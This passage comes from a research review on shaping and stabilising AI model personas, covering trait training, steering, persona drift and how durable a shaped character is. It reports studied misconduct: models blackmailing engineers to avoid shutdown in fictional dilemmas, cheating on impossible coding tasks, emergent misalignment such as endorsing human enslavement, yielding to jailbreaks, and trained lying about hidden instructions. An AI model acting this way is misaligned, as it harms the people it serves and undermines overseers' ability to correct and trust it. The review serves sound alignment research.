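But harmless training did much of the same damage. Training on secure code reduced stability by 60 per cent, which makes the spread about two and a half times as large. Fine-tuning a model for any purpose may therefore make its role-play less consistent. Only the difference between the two effects depends on harmful content, and that difference is much smaller than the headline figure.

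The word "collapse" also fits one of the results poorly. If the characters had become hard to tell apart, their average answers should have moved closer together. Instead, they moved further apart, by 70 per cent on average, because the characters became cruder and their more extreme ratings exaggerated every disagreement.

More direct evidence for blurring comes from the activations of one model, Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente recorded them for 1,000 different characters and estimated the number of independent directions along which the characters differed. At the last layer, the estimate fell by 10.5 per cent after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only half a point. Each kind of training was run only once, so the gap at the last layer could also reflect chance differences between runs. It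 is plausible that harmful training in particular blurs a model's characters, but the evidence is still thin.

### More challenging advice without a ruder model

Training can also change what a model does while leaving its other traits roughly unchanged. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied models that give personal advice. They use "persona collapse" differently from Costa and Vicente, to mean that a model takes the same reassuring approach to everyone. On 1,280 situations from Reddit, one automated judge classed 91 to 99.8 per cent of replies from three leading models as supportive in the same way, compared with 46 per cent of replies written by people. Two other judges gave lower figures for the models, but still found them far more uniform than people.

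The researchers wanted a model that would challenge people when they needed it. They first trained a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, to imitate human replies. The trained model challenged people more, but its replies were often contemptuous. In a blind comparison, raters preferred its replies to the original model's only about a quarter of the time.

Their second method had the model imitate the human advisers' approach in its own words. For each situation, the model wrote three ordinary replies and three guided by an explanation of what the human adviser seemed to be doing. The researchers kept the reply from each set of six that was closest to the adviser's approach, and fine-tuned the model on the replies they kept. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. Another language model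 scored the replies on qualities such as tone, honesty and potential harm.

To check for side effects, Kumar and colleagues ran each trained model's replies through the original model and measured how far the activations had moved along seven trait directions: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, apathetic and humorous. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations of the original model's replies. The first column covers posts that needed a challenge and that a classifier correctly flagged from the model's activations.

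| Model | Challenged when needed | Challenged when not needed | Shift in other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 2 to 5% | none, by definition |
| Trained to imitate people | 63% | 12% | impolite +2.4, apathetic +2.1, humorous +1.6, evil +1.5 |
| Trained on its own guided replies, then for quality | 61% | 2 to 5% | within about 0.3 on all seven |

Both trained models challenged people about three times as often as the original, but only the one that had imitated people became much ruder. This is good evidence that the side effects came from the examples rather than from the new behaviour itself. A model that imitates rude Reddit comments learns rudeness along with candour. Examples the model writes itself differ from its usual replies mainly in the approach the researchers selected.

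The small shifts are limited evidence that the model's other traits stayed the same, because some of the directions may be poor measures. A model that challenges people three times as often should score lower on sycophancy, yet after fine-tuning on the guided replies alone, the score moved by only 0.02. The sycophancy direction was barely better than chance at telling challenging replies from others. The impolite direction separated contemptuous replies from the rest almost perfectly, so the finding that the model did not become rude is solid. The finding that nothing else changed is weaker. None of the seven directions is a Big Five trait.

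The result also depends on which model processes the replies. On a separate measure of how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character, the fine-tuned model had shifted by only −0.06 when the original model processed its replies, but by −0.63 when it processed them itself. Something had therefore changed inside the fine-tuned model that did not show in its text.

In 56 per cent of comparisons, human raters thought the final model's advice was more likely than the original model's to help in the long run. They also rated it slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the automated judges had predicted less harm.

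### Training a whole character

The studies discussed so far each changed one trait or habit. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) set out to give a model an entire character. AI companies were already doing this but had not published the details. The researchers trained three small models to take on each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

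They began by writing a "constitution" for each character, about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes being comfortable joking about its own imperfections. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of prompts with the constitution in front of it, while the model in training answered the same prompts without it. This gave pairs of replies, one in character and one not. A method called direct preference optimisation trains on such pairs by comparing the new model with the old one:

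margin = gain in log probability of the reply in character − gain in log probability of the other reply

Training increases this margin, so it makes replies in character more likely and also makes the model's old manner less likely.

In the last step, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia entry about its character and values, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Further fine-tuning on this text was meant to fill in details that ten statements leave out.

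Maiya and colleagues measured the result without relying on self-report. They gave each model two traits at a time from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge inferred the choice from the reply. They used 25,000 such choices to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a trait 200 points above another would be chosen in about 76 per cent of their pairings.

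After training on the loving character, the models chose gentle traits more often and arrogant ones less, though the character's constitution described only what the model should be. The researchers conclude that training acts on the character as a whole. Part of the result is arithmetic, because Elo scores are relative and the points one trait gains have to come from others. But this does not explain why the traits that lost points were the natural opposites of the wanted ones, or why the three models became so alike. The correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from .44 to .87.

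Maiya and colleagues report that training had little effect on ability, except for the malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. But their figures for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, show another exception.

| Model | Before training | Loving | Flourishing (candid and ethical) | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 35.6 |
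| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with each of the two kind characters, several times the margin of error of about 1.2 points on each score. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did worse on this test, among others. But Gemma improved slightly, and Qwen gained more than 10 points on a test of common sense, so making a model kinder doesn't always lower its scores.

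GLM 4.5 Air also judged the trained characters' writing more coherent than that of steered ones in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons. The same model had written the training examples, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge that their automated judges could introduce bias and circularity.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

In an earlier Anthropic study, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. Their main difficulty was that good behaviour did not spread far enough, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

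Training the model on good answers to dilemmas like those in the test improved its test scores, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits of its behaviour. The model had apparently learned only how to act in dilemmas of that kind. Training on ethical advice worked better. In these examples, a user faces a dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through. Although the model never faces the dilemma itself, its own conduct improved in situations quite unlike the training.

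*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, on the website Clauday, reports that training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test. In another comparison, training on good answers reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent. When the same answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

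Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They also trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This reduced misconduct by more than a factor of three, though the material was unrelated to the test. But some of the advice's benefit could come from its longer answers with reasoning, which give the model more text to learn from, or from its wider range of situations compared with a set of near-copies of one test.

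Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about how well such training generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experience of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to search for training that would generalise after the obvious kind failed, but it suggests that their success is not yet typical.

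### When training spreads too far or too little

Researchers judge the spread of good and bad behaviour by different standards, which partly explains why bad behaviour seems to spread easily and good behaviour hardly at all. GPT-4o's 20 per cent of misaligned answers was alarming because the starting rate was zero and because even one answer in favour of enslaving humans is unacceptable. If training for honesty changed a model's conduct in only 20 per cent of new situations, developers would say that it had failed to generalise.

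Good behaviour also has less room to spread. An ordinary assistant already answers most questions helpfully, so training towards a better character can improve only the cases where it still fails. Those cases are probably unusual and unlike most training examples.

Some of the difference seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Unexplained security flaws are hard to explain unless the assistant is careless or malicious. The effect largely disappeared when the user had asked for the flaws, perhaps because the request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write them. A good answer to a test dilemma can be explained more narrowly, as the right response to that kind of story. Adding the reasoning ties the answer to values that would apply elsewhere, which may help the good behaviour spread.

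This account explains the effect of warmth training less well. The rewritten replies kept their facts and implied nothing bad about the assistant, but the models trained on them became less accurate. The more likely cause is the human habit of softening the truth to be kind, and careful examples may not be enough to break the link between warmth and softening the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Kumar and colleagues' quality training resembles the first idea because its scores covered honesty as well as tone. But they checked knowledge with the same kind of standard test that missed the warm models' mistakes.

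When a trait spreads, it does so unevenly, much as people coached in extraversion became more sociable but no more assertive. Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences generated by a model told to be evil, and found the most misalignment when they phrased their questions like the training examples. The models trained on insecure code likewise misbehaved more when asked to answer in the form of computer code. A developer who tests in only one format could therefore miss a side effect or overestimate how widely a wanted trait has spread.

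Model size also matters. Emergent misalignment was almost absent in weaker models, and it grew with size in most of the model families that other researchers have tested. Maiya and colleagues' models all had fewer than 10 billion weights and Kumar and colleagues' had about 7 billion, so the side effects that were modest in those two studies may be greater in the much larger models that most people use.

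## How long a shaped profile lasts in a model

Trials in people check whether a trait change has lasted by following up months later, but time alone does not change a model. A long conversation, a conflicting instruction or task, or more training might wear away its character. A character can survive one of these and not the others, so a developer who calls it durable needs to specify which ones it survives. The risks also depend on how the developer shaped the model, since a prompt or a steering vector acts only while it is in use.

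| Method | What can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A lot of later text, or a newer instruction |
| Steering vector | Text that pushes the activations the other way |
| Training | Unfamiliar situations, strong instructions and later training |

### Over a long conversation

A 100-word instruction makes up half the text after 100 words of conversation, but only 2 per cent after 4,900. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research suggesting that prompted characters fade for roughly this reason, because the model gives the instruction less weight as the text grows. That paper and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) both cite an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

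Asking a model about its character could reinforce that character, so researchers need a way to measure drift without affecting it. *SPASM* (2026) puts a fixed set of questions to a separate copy of the model before each turn. The copy has the same instruction and conversation so far, and the researchers compare its answers with those from before the conversation began.

A model can also slip out of the character its developer trained into it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its activations. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies to get a direction they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

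Other AI models played the users in sets of 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

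The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, although that in turn depends on the conversation so far. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This doesn't fit the word "drift", which suggests a change that builds up as the conversation gets longer.

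A model can also return to its usual character. In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to play a broker who sells inside information and gave unethical advice for several turns. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The result of a test at turn 15 may therefore depend more on the question asked at that turn than on the fourteen turns before it.

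*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) also suggests that a character's experiences change its profile more than repeated testing does. In six models, including GPT-5.5, the Big Five scores of prompted characters changed by an average of 0.03 to 0.08 when researchers repeated the test, and by 0.10 to 0.16 after the characters had gone through a life event and reflected on it.

Slipping out of character matters for safety. Lu and colleagues found that the further a reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of .39 to .52). But distance doesn't show which character the model has taken on. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

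When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end of the axis, both models' self-descriptions became more agreeable. Gemma's also became less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's became less open. A model that drifts away from the assistant end might therefore change on several traits at once, but the researchers did not track the Big Five during the conversations.

To hold a model in place, they used a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

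correction = minimum − position, if the position is below the minimum; otherwise 0

If the minimum is 5, capping pushes an activation at 3 by 2 towards the assistant end and leaves one at 7 unchanged. An ordinary steering vector would push both. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That result doesn't cover long conversations, and the evidence on drift is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, the original Llama encouraged a simulated user who was hinting at suicide, while the capped version recognised the distress. None of the three models was among the most capable available, and the users in the main experiment were all simulated.

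Fine-tuning may hold a character steadier than a prompt does. *Point of Order* (2025) used models to play the speakers in long simulated public meetings and measured how accurately each turn could be matched to its speaker. Between early and late turns, that accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons, which is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about one time in eight. Some of the change in the fine-tuned models was also an improvement, as later turns were often easier to attribute, apparently because the growing transcript came to resemble the transcripts used in training.

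### When an instruction or a task pulls the other way

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their 11 trained characters would drop their roles when instructed to. They added one of eight instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer naturally, to each of 500 prompts. A classifier then predicted the character from the reply. Characters created only by a prompt dropped their roles most easily. Steered characters kept their roles well in two of the three models, and trained characters kept theirs best on average.

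The comparison is a little unfair to prompting, because a prompted model that drops its role when the user asks is following the newer instruction. A trained model answers in character by default, so the same instruction doesn't require it to change. Still, a developer who doesn't want users to switch a character off has good reason to prefer training.

In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model wrote the next when the user asked for more, so the conversation already contained an example of the old manner. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was .86 to .95, so the character usually came back at once. Without the final stage of training, in which the model writes about itself, the score was .66 to .84. The test covers only one reply from the trained model, so it can't show whether the character would last for fifty replies.

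A character that nobody can override would cause problems, so it helps to test a model with good instructions as well as bad ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They rewarded a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness and caution about risks, in conversations that made up 5 per cent of its reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without those conversations. The table gives average scores on five health and mental-health tests, where higher is better.

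| Instruction before the test | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | .395 | .455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | .144 | .336 |
| Give forbidden mental-health replies | .184 | .423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | .483 | .548 |

The instruction to give poor medical guidance worsened the trait-trained model's performance about half as much as the comparison model's. The instruction to be careful helped both equally. The training had made the model more resistant to harmful instructions without making it less responsive to instructions in general.

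Traits can also carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with trait conversations that were all about health and again made up 5 per cent of the total. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from .136 to .400.

Rules seem to carry over less well. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships under a charter with seven rules. They first trained models on 190 million tokens of documents covering all seven rules. This stage, called midtraining, comes after a model has learned general language but before it learns to be an assistant. Later training examples demonstrated only five of the rules, and the models learned those fully. GLM-4.5-Air followed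 the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a version trained without the charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 37 and 26 per cent.

Even the name given to an AI can affect how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional dilemma in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. They suspect that under another name the model falls back on expectations about AI from its original training text, many of them from science fiction.

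### After more training

Several teams have tried to give a model a character early, before it learns to be an assistant, hoping the character will outlast later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. OpenAI, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, tested documents from the same collection in a model about the size of its o4-mini. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each team then trained its models on other material.

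| Study | Early material | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens | About 4 billion tokens of conversations and other examples, then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies | Harmful choices in 9% of cases, against 34% without the material |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens | Reasoning training on mathematics, code and questions | A small difference on similar questions, and no consistent one in realistic tests |
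| Minder and colleagues | 2.7 billion tokens of comments | Assistant training, then 60,000 chemistry examples | Weaker values, but still better than in models without early comments |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues' figures come from multiple-choice questions that were also the basis for the documents. OpenAI found a smaller difference on those questions too, which faded as the tests became less like the documents. OpenAI also used only about a sixteenth as much material and a different kind of later training.

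It is also unclear whether the effect that survived was the character itself. Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents about badly behaved AI, and after the later training stages it made fewer harmful choices than the model with no added documents. OpenAI found that documents about good behaviour and documents about bad behaviour both left models at or above the baseline on its chat tests. These results suggest that the documents may simply have made AI behaviour a more prominent subject, which would help a model learn good behaviour later whichever behaviour they described.

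Kutasov and colleagues had a more encouraging result with documents about Claude's constitution. In a small Claude model, the improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training on mathematics and code, as OpenAI did, is a harder test of whether a character lasts.

Minder and colleagues come closest to showing that timing matters. They compared spreading comments throughout pretraining with adding the same comments only at the end. In a model with 3 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens, spreading the comments out reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than adding them at the end. In a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was about 4 points. The benefit in the dilemmas also depended on whether the assistant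 training matched the character in the comments.

Training on the 60,000 chemistry examples then weakened the values of every model, but those with early comments still scored higher than the rest. The models also became easier to jailbreak, and early comments gave no clear protection. On one set of jailbreaks, the success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples, one for every 20 chemistry examples, kept the rate at about 2 per cent and preserved most of the values too. The size of the loss in values is less certain than the benefit of mixing in safety examples, because the chemistry training left the models unable to answer with a single letter and the researchers had to change how they scored the values.

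A very small amount of later training can largely override a model's shaped character if it contradicts that character. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical later training can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on first. Baines and colleagues reproduced this with their ship dispatcher. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the training examples instead favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

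Those 164 examples, 2 per cent of the total, showed which motive should take priority, while the other 8,028 gave the model no reason to prefer either. A developer can't assume that a character will last through later training just because most of the examples are compatible with it. The task was invented and fairly simple, and the researchers ran most conditions only once, but the reverse test gave a similar result. A model trained on documents about profit ended up choosing profit 46 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent.

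In conversation, the dispatcher still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so researchers who followed up only by asking the model about its values would have found them intact.

A trait can also remain detectable inside a model that rarely shows it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through ten generations of models, each trained on number sequences from the one before. The original model had learned the trait from text about owls and showed it in every test. The first generation showed it 56 per cent of the time and the tenth 21 per cent. A measure based on activations fell less, to between 56 and 58 per cent of the original model's level. This tests how well a trait passes from model to model, which is harder than lasting in one.

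Repeated training can strengthen a model's traits as well as weaken them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits mostly held steady or decayed over repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data. Direct preference optimisation, which Maiya and colleagues used on pairs of replies, could strengthen traits from round to round when each round continued training the same model. This effect disappeared when each round started from the base model.

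### Undoing an unwanted trait

If a few examples can override the character a developer wants, a few should also be able to restore it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 75 per cent of the time on average after harmful training. Three passes through 800 examples brought the rate close to zero. This worked even with the same unsafe examples that had caused the problem, because the model learned to match the probabilities that a well-behaved model gave to each possible next word. The text of the examples therefore mattered less than the model being copied.

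Retraining may improve a model's behaviour without fully reversing the internal change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that became malicious after training on insecure code and improved after further training on correct data. When the correct data concerned health instead of code, activity in the "toxic persona" feature fell but did not return to its original level. Another round of training could test whether the remaining activity makes the malicious behaviour easier to bring back.

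An unwanted trait might return partly because later training often adjusts traits without removing them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions taken from OLMo-3-7B's activations early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Training had made some traits less prominent, mostly during preference optimisation, but the model could still express them.

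Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model and a comparison model on bad medical advice. Both learned to give worse advice, and their scores on one health test fell by similar amounts, 0.31 for the trait-trained model and 0.35 for the comparison model. But the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model, which lost only 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, while the comparison model lost 0.36. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits it rewarded.

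## What carries over from people to models, with a worked test

Psychology could offer AI developers findings, such as which traits tend to change together, or only methods, such as control groups and outside raters. The findings carry over only if traits go together, and change, for similar reasons in people and models, but the methods don't depend on that.

### Why traits go together in people

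Psychologists explain the correlations between the Big Five traits in three main ways. A shared cause, such as the proposed metatrait of stability, may affect several traits. The traits may affect each other. Or people with a high opinion of themselves may rate themselves well on everything.

In *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) argue that parts of personality influence one another, beginning with the parts of a single trait. Someone who dislikes people will find it hard to enjoy parties, so liking people and liking parties go together even if no underlying extraversion produces both. On this account, a change in one part of a trait should gradually spread to the parts connected to it. In PEACH, the gain in sociability had not clearly spread to assertiveness or energy three months after the coaching, though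 the effect may take longer to appear.

Genetic data can help separate a shared cause from mutual influence. Children inherit their parents' variants at random, much as an experiment assigns treatments at random. If neuroticism is a single cause, a variant that raises it should raise worry, guilt and loneliness in proportion to how strongly each depends on neuroticism. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) reports that many variants fit this pattern. Others are associated with worry, nervousness and tension but not with loneliness or guilt, so they don't seem to act through the broad trait.

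That test covered only the parts of neuroticism. For the links between the Big Five, *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) estimated how far the same genetic variants are associated with different traits, using data from 237,390 to 682,688 people per trait. The strongest genetic correlation was −.51, between neuroticism and agreeableness. Neuroticism and openness had almost none (−.01). Shared genes suggest a shared cause, but the same correlation would appear if anxiety made people irritable, because a variant that raised neuroticism would then also lower agreeableness. The traits were also self-reported, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers may reflect how they wish to appear.

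Self-flattery can't explain all of the correlations. *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings of the same people by different raters. The raters agreed moderately on the two metatraits, but the tendency to rate someone well on everything was mostly specific to each rater. *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?* (DeYoung, Tai and colleagues, 2026) controlled for rater bias, the habit of agreeing with every statement, and items that mix two traits. Anger, for example, combines high neuroticism with low agreeableness, so a test that counts it under only one of them makes the two traits look more closely related than they are.

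With all these controls, the Big Five still correlated in the pattern of stability and plasticity. The two metatraits did not consistently correlate with each other, which counts against a single general factor above them. *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?* (Richardson, Bates and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that the general factor is probably a product of statistical models that don't allow for mixed items.

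So the metatraits are probably more than an artefact of questionnaires. It is still unclear whether stability is a cause that a therapist or coach could act on, because a real correlation between traits can also come from the traits influencing each other.

### Why they go together in models

A model has no genes or childhood, so its traits must go together for other reasons. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) looks for the reason in the text that models learn from. It sets out the theory, mentioned earlier in connection with insecure code, that a model learns to imitate many characters and later training selects one of them. In one experiment it discusses, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states. A nineteenth-century writer could have done both. Marks and colleagues explain such pairings by arguing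 that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other".

If Marks and colleagues are right, spillover should be easier to forecast in a model than in a person. In people, correlations between traits can't predict the effect of an intervention, because the effect depends on where the intervention acts. But on their account, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, and the model infers the rest from characters in the text it learned from. Training is then more like learning that a stranger is conscientious, when the correlations can be used to forecast the stranger's other traits. With the standard human correlations, training that raised conscientiousness by 0.50 standard deviations would raise agreeableness by about 0.22 standard deviations and lower neuroticism by about as much.

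This forecast can only be rough, since the characters in novels and forum posts are not a representative sample of people. The steering experiments by Blas and colleagues give it mixed support. Most models matched the human pattern for the pair agreeableness and conscientiousness, but hardly any did for the pair neuroticism and conscientiousness. Training would be a fairer test, because a steering vector changes the activations directly and gives the model no examples to learn a character from.

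The theory also makes a common objection less damaging. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's profile reflects frequent patterns in language rather than psychological states. That may well be true, but those patterns could still determine which traits change together when a developer trains the model.

Training can also create links that ordinary text does not contain, such as one between helpfulness and talking about bees. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on two sets of short stories about people. In one set, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone said "don't". In the other, dismissive characters talked about crows instead. After training on both sets, the assistant talked about bees more often than crows, apparently because it resembled the helpful characters more. When it was prompted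 to be unhelpful and dismissive, it talked about crows more often.

A developer can therefore change which traits go together in a model, which no psychologist can do with a population of people. A developer can also do this by accident. In another experiment, the assistant learned more from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters elsewhere, even though the university played no part in the story.

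Researchers have also looked for the links inside models, in the overlap between trait directions. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering became much weaker when they tried to remove the overlap between all five of their directions, so they separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They think the model needs the shared part to respond sensibly. Removing any overlap weakens the push, though, and that could also explain the result. Frising and Balcells found hardly any overlap between their regression directions, so it is not always there.

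The assistant character may be another source of correlation. Lu and colleagues found that their assistant axis lay close to the direction along which a model's characters differ most. Pushing a model towards "good assistant" could therefore change several traits at once, in its behaviour as well as its self-description.

### Practice, motivation and adjusted weights

Jackson and Wright find four mechanisms in theories of how people change: preconditions, triggers, reinforcers and integrators (roughly, whatever makes a new behaviour part of the person). Only reinforcers have an obvious counterpart in fine-tuning, which makes the developer's preferred replies more likely. Maiya and colleagues had models write about their own characters, which looks like reflection, and the characters were less robust without this stage. But the stage also gave the models far more in-character text to learn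 from, so it may have worked through repetition alone.

Practice can also change how other people treat someone, which may help maintain the new trait. A model's training examples have no such effect.

Wanting to change has no clear counterpart in models either. Asselmann and colleagues describe personality interventions as helping people towards goals they endorse themselves, whereas a developer sets a model's goal and training adjusts the weights whether or not the model endorses it. Even in people, motivation seems to matter more for some traits than others. In Hudson's 2021 studies, conscientiousness rose without it, but emotional stability did not.

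The apparent motive of the character in the examples seems to be what matters in a model. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children, who learn to bully if praised for bullying but learn to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. Their advice on confidential instructions follows the same logic. A developer could train an assistant to deny having such instructions or to say that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the contents secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that only the false denial would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. This prediction fits the finding that training on insecure code did little harm when the user in the examples had asked for it.

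### The case against the comparison

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject giving models human personality tests. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that when a test has been calibrated on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, its scores lose their meaning outside that population unless researchers validate the test again.

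A model can get an ordinary human score on many personality questionnaires by giving the same answer to every statement. These questionnaires word half their statements in reverse, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything therefore gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

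Sühr and colleagues test the analogy by checking measurement invariance, which Olaru and colleagues also tested in PEACH. Sühr and colleagues report that the loadings, which link each answer to the trait, differ between people and models, which means the questionnaire is not measuring the same thing in both. This is a serious objection to saying that a model is as extraverted as the average person. It is less serious for studies of change, because all three target traits in PEACH also failed a version of the test, and that failure meant only that the traits' facets had changed unevenly.

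The comparison has deeper problems than the questionnaires. A person's behaviour varies between work and home, but a model can play hundreds of characters, and Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't settled whether to treat it as an individual or a population. A model also has no daily life between tests to draw it back to its earlier behaviour, so we can't use figures on how fast a change fades in people to predict how fast it will fade in a model. Finally, a developer can alter a model's activations or weights directly, and can target one trait by comparing examples of it with examples of its opposite. The nearest equivalent in people is a drug such as paroxetine, which can't be targeted this way.

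Other researchers think psychology has more to offer than this. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the assistant much as one would about a person, but are wary of reasoning this way about the language model that produces it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) goes further and argues that the tools clinical psychologists use to assess emotion suit what is inside models. Its evidence is that researchers can read emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of trained assistants. That is good evidence that models learn about emotion from ordinary text, but it doesn't show that an assistant has a stable personality of its own, since a model needs to represent a character's fear just to continue a ghost story.

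Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it, then denied it, then apologised and confirmed it again. Strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a model playing its character badly. That explanation is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute. They say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

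A developer can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because a trial compares a trained model with an untrained copy and doesn't require the model to resemble a person. Even Sühr and colleagues see an opportunity, because researchers can change one thing about a model and observe the effect directly, which psychologists can rarely do with people. They object to the labels and would prefer traits on which models are known to differ. A careful developer could add some of these, such as Contreras's guardedness and verbosity, to the Big Five.

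### A trial of a more conscientious model

Suppose a developer wants an office assistant to be more conscientious, which means keeping work in order, finishing it and admitting when it hasn't. The developer writes two replies to each of 5,000 requests, keeping the facts the same and the length about equal. One reply shows planning, checking and honest reporting, and the other shows no particular level of conscientiousness. The developer then trains four copies of the model on the conscientious replies and four on the neutral ones. The copies in each group differ only in random details of training, such as the order of the examples.

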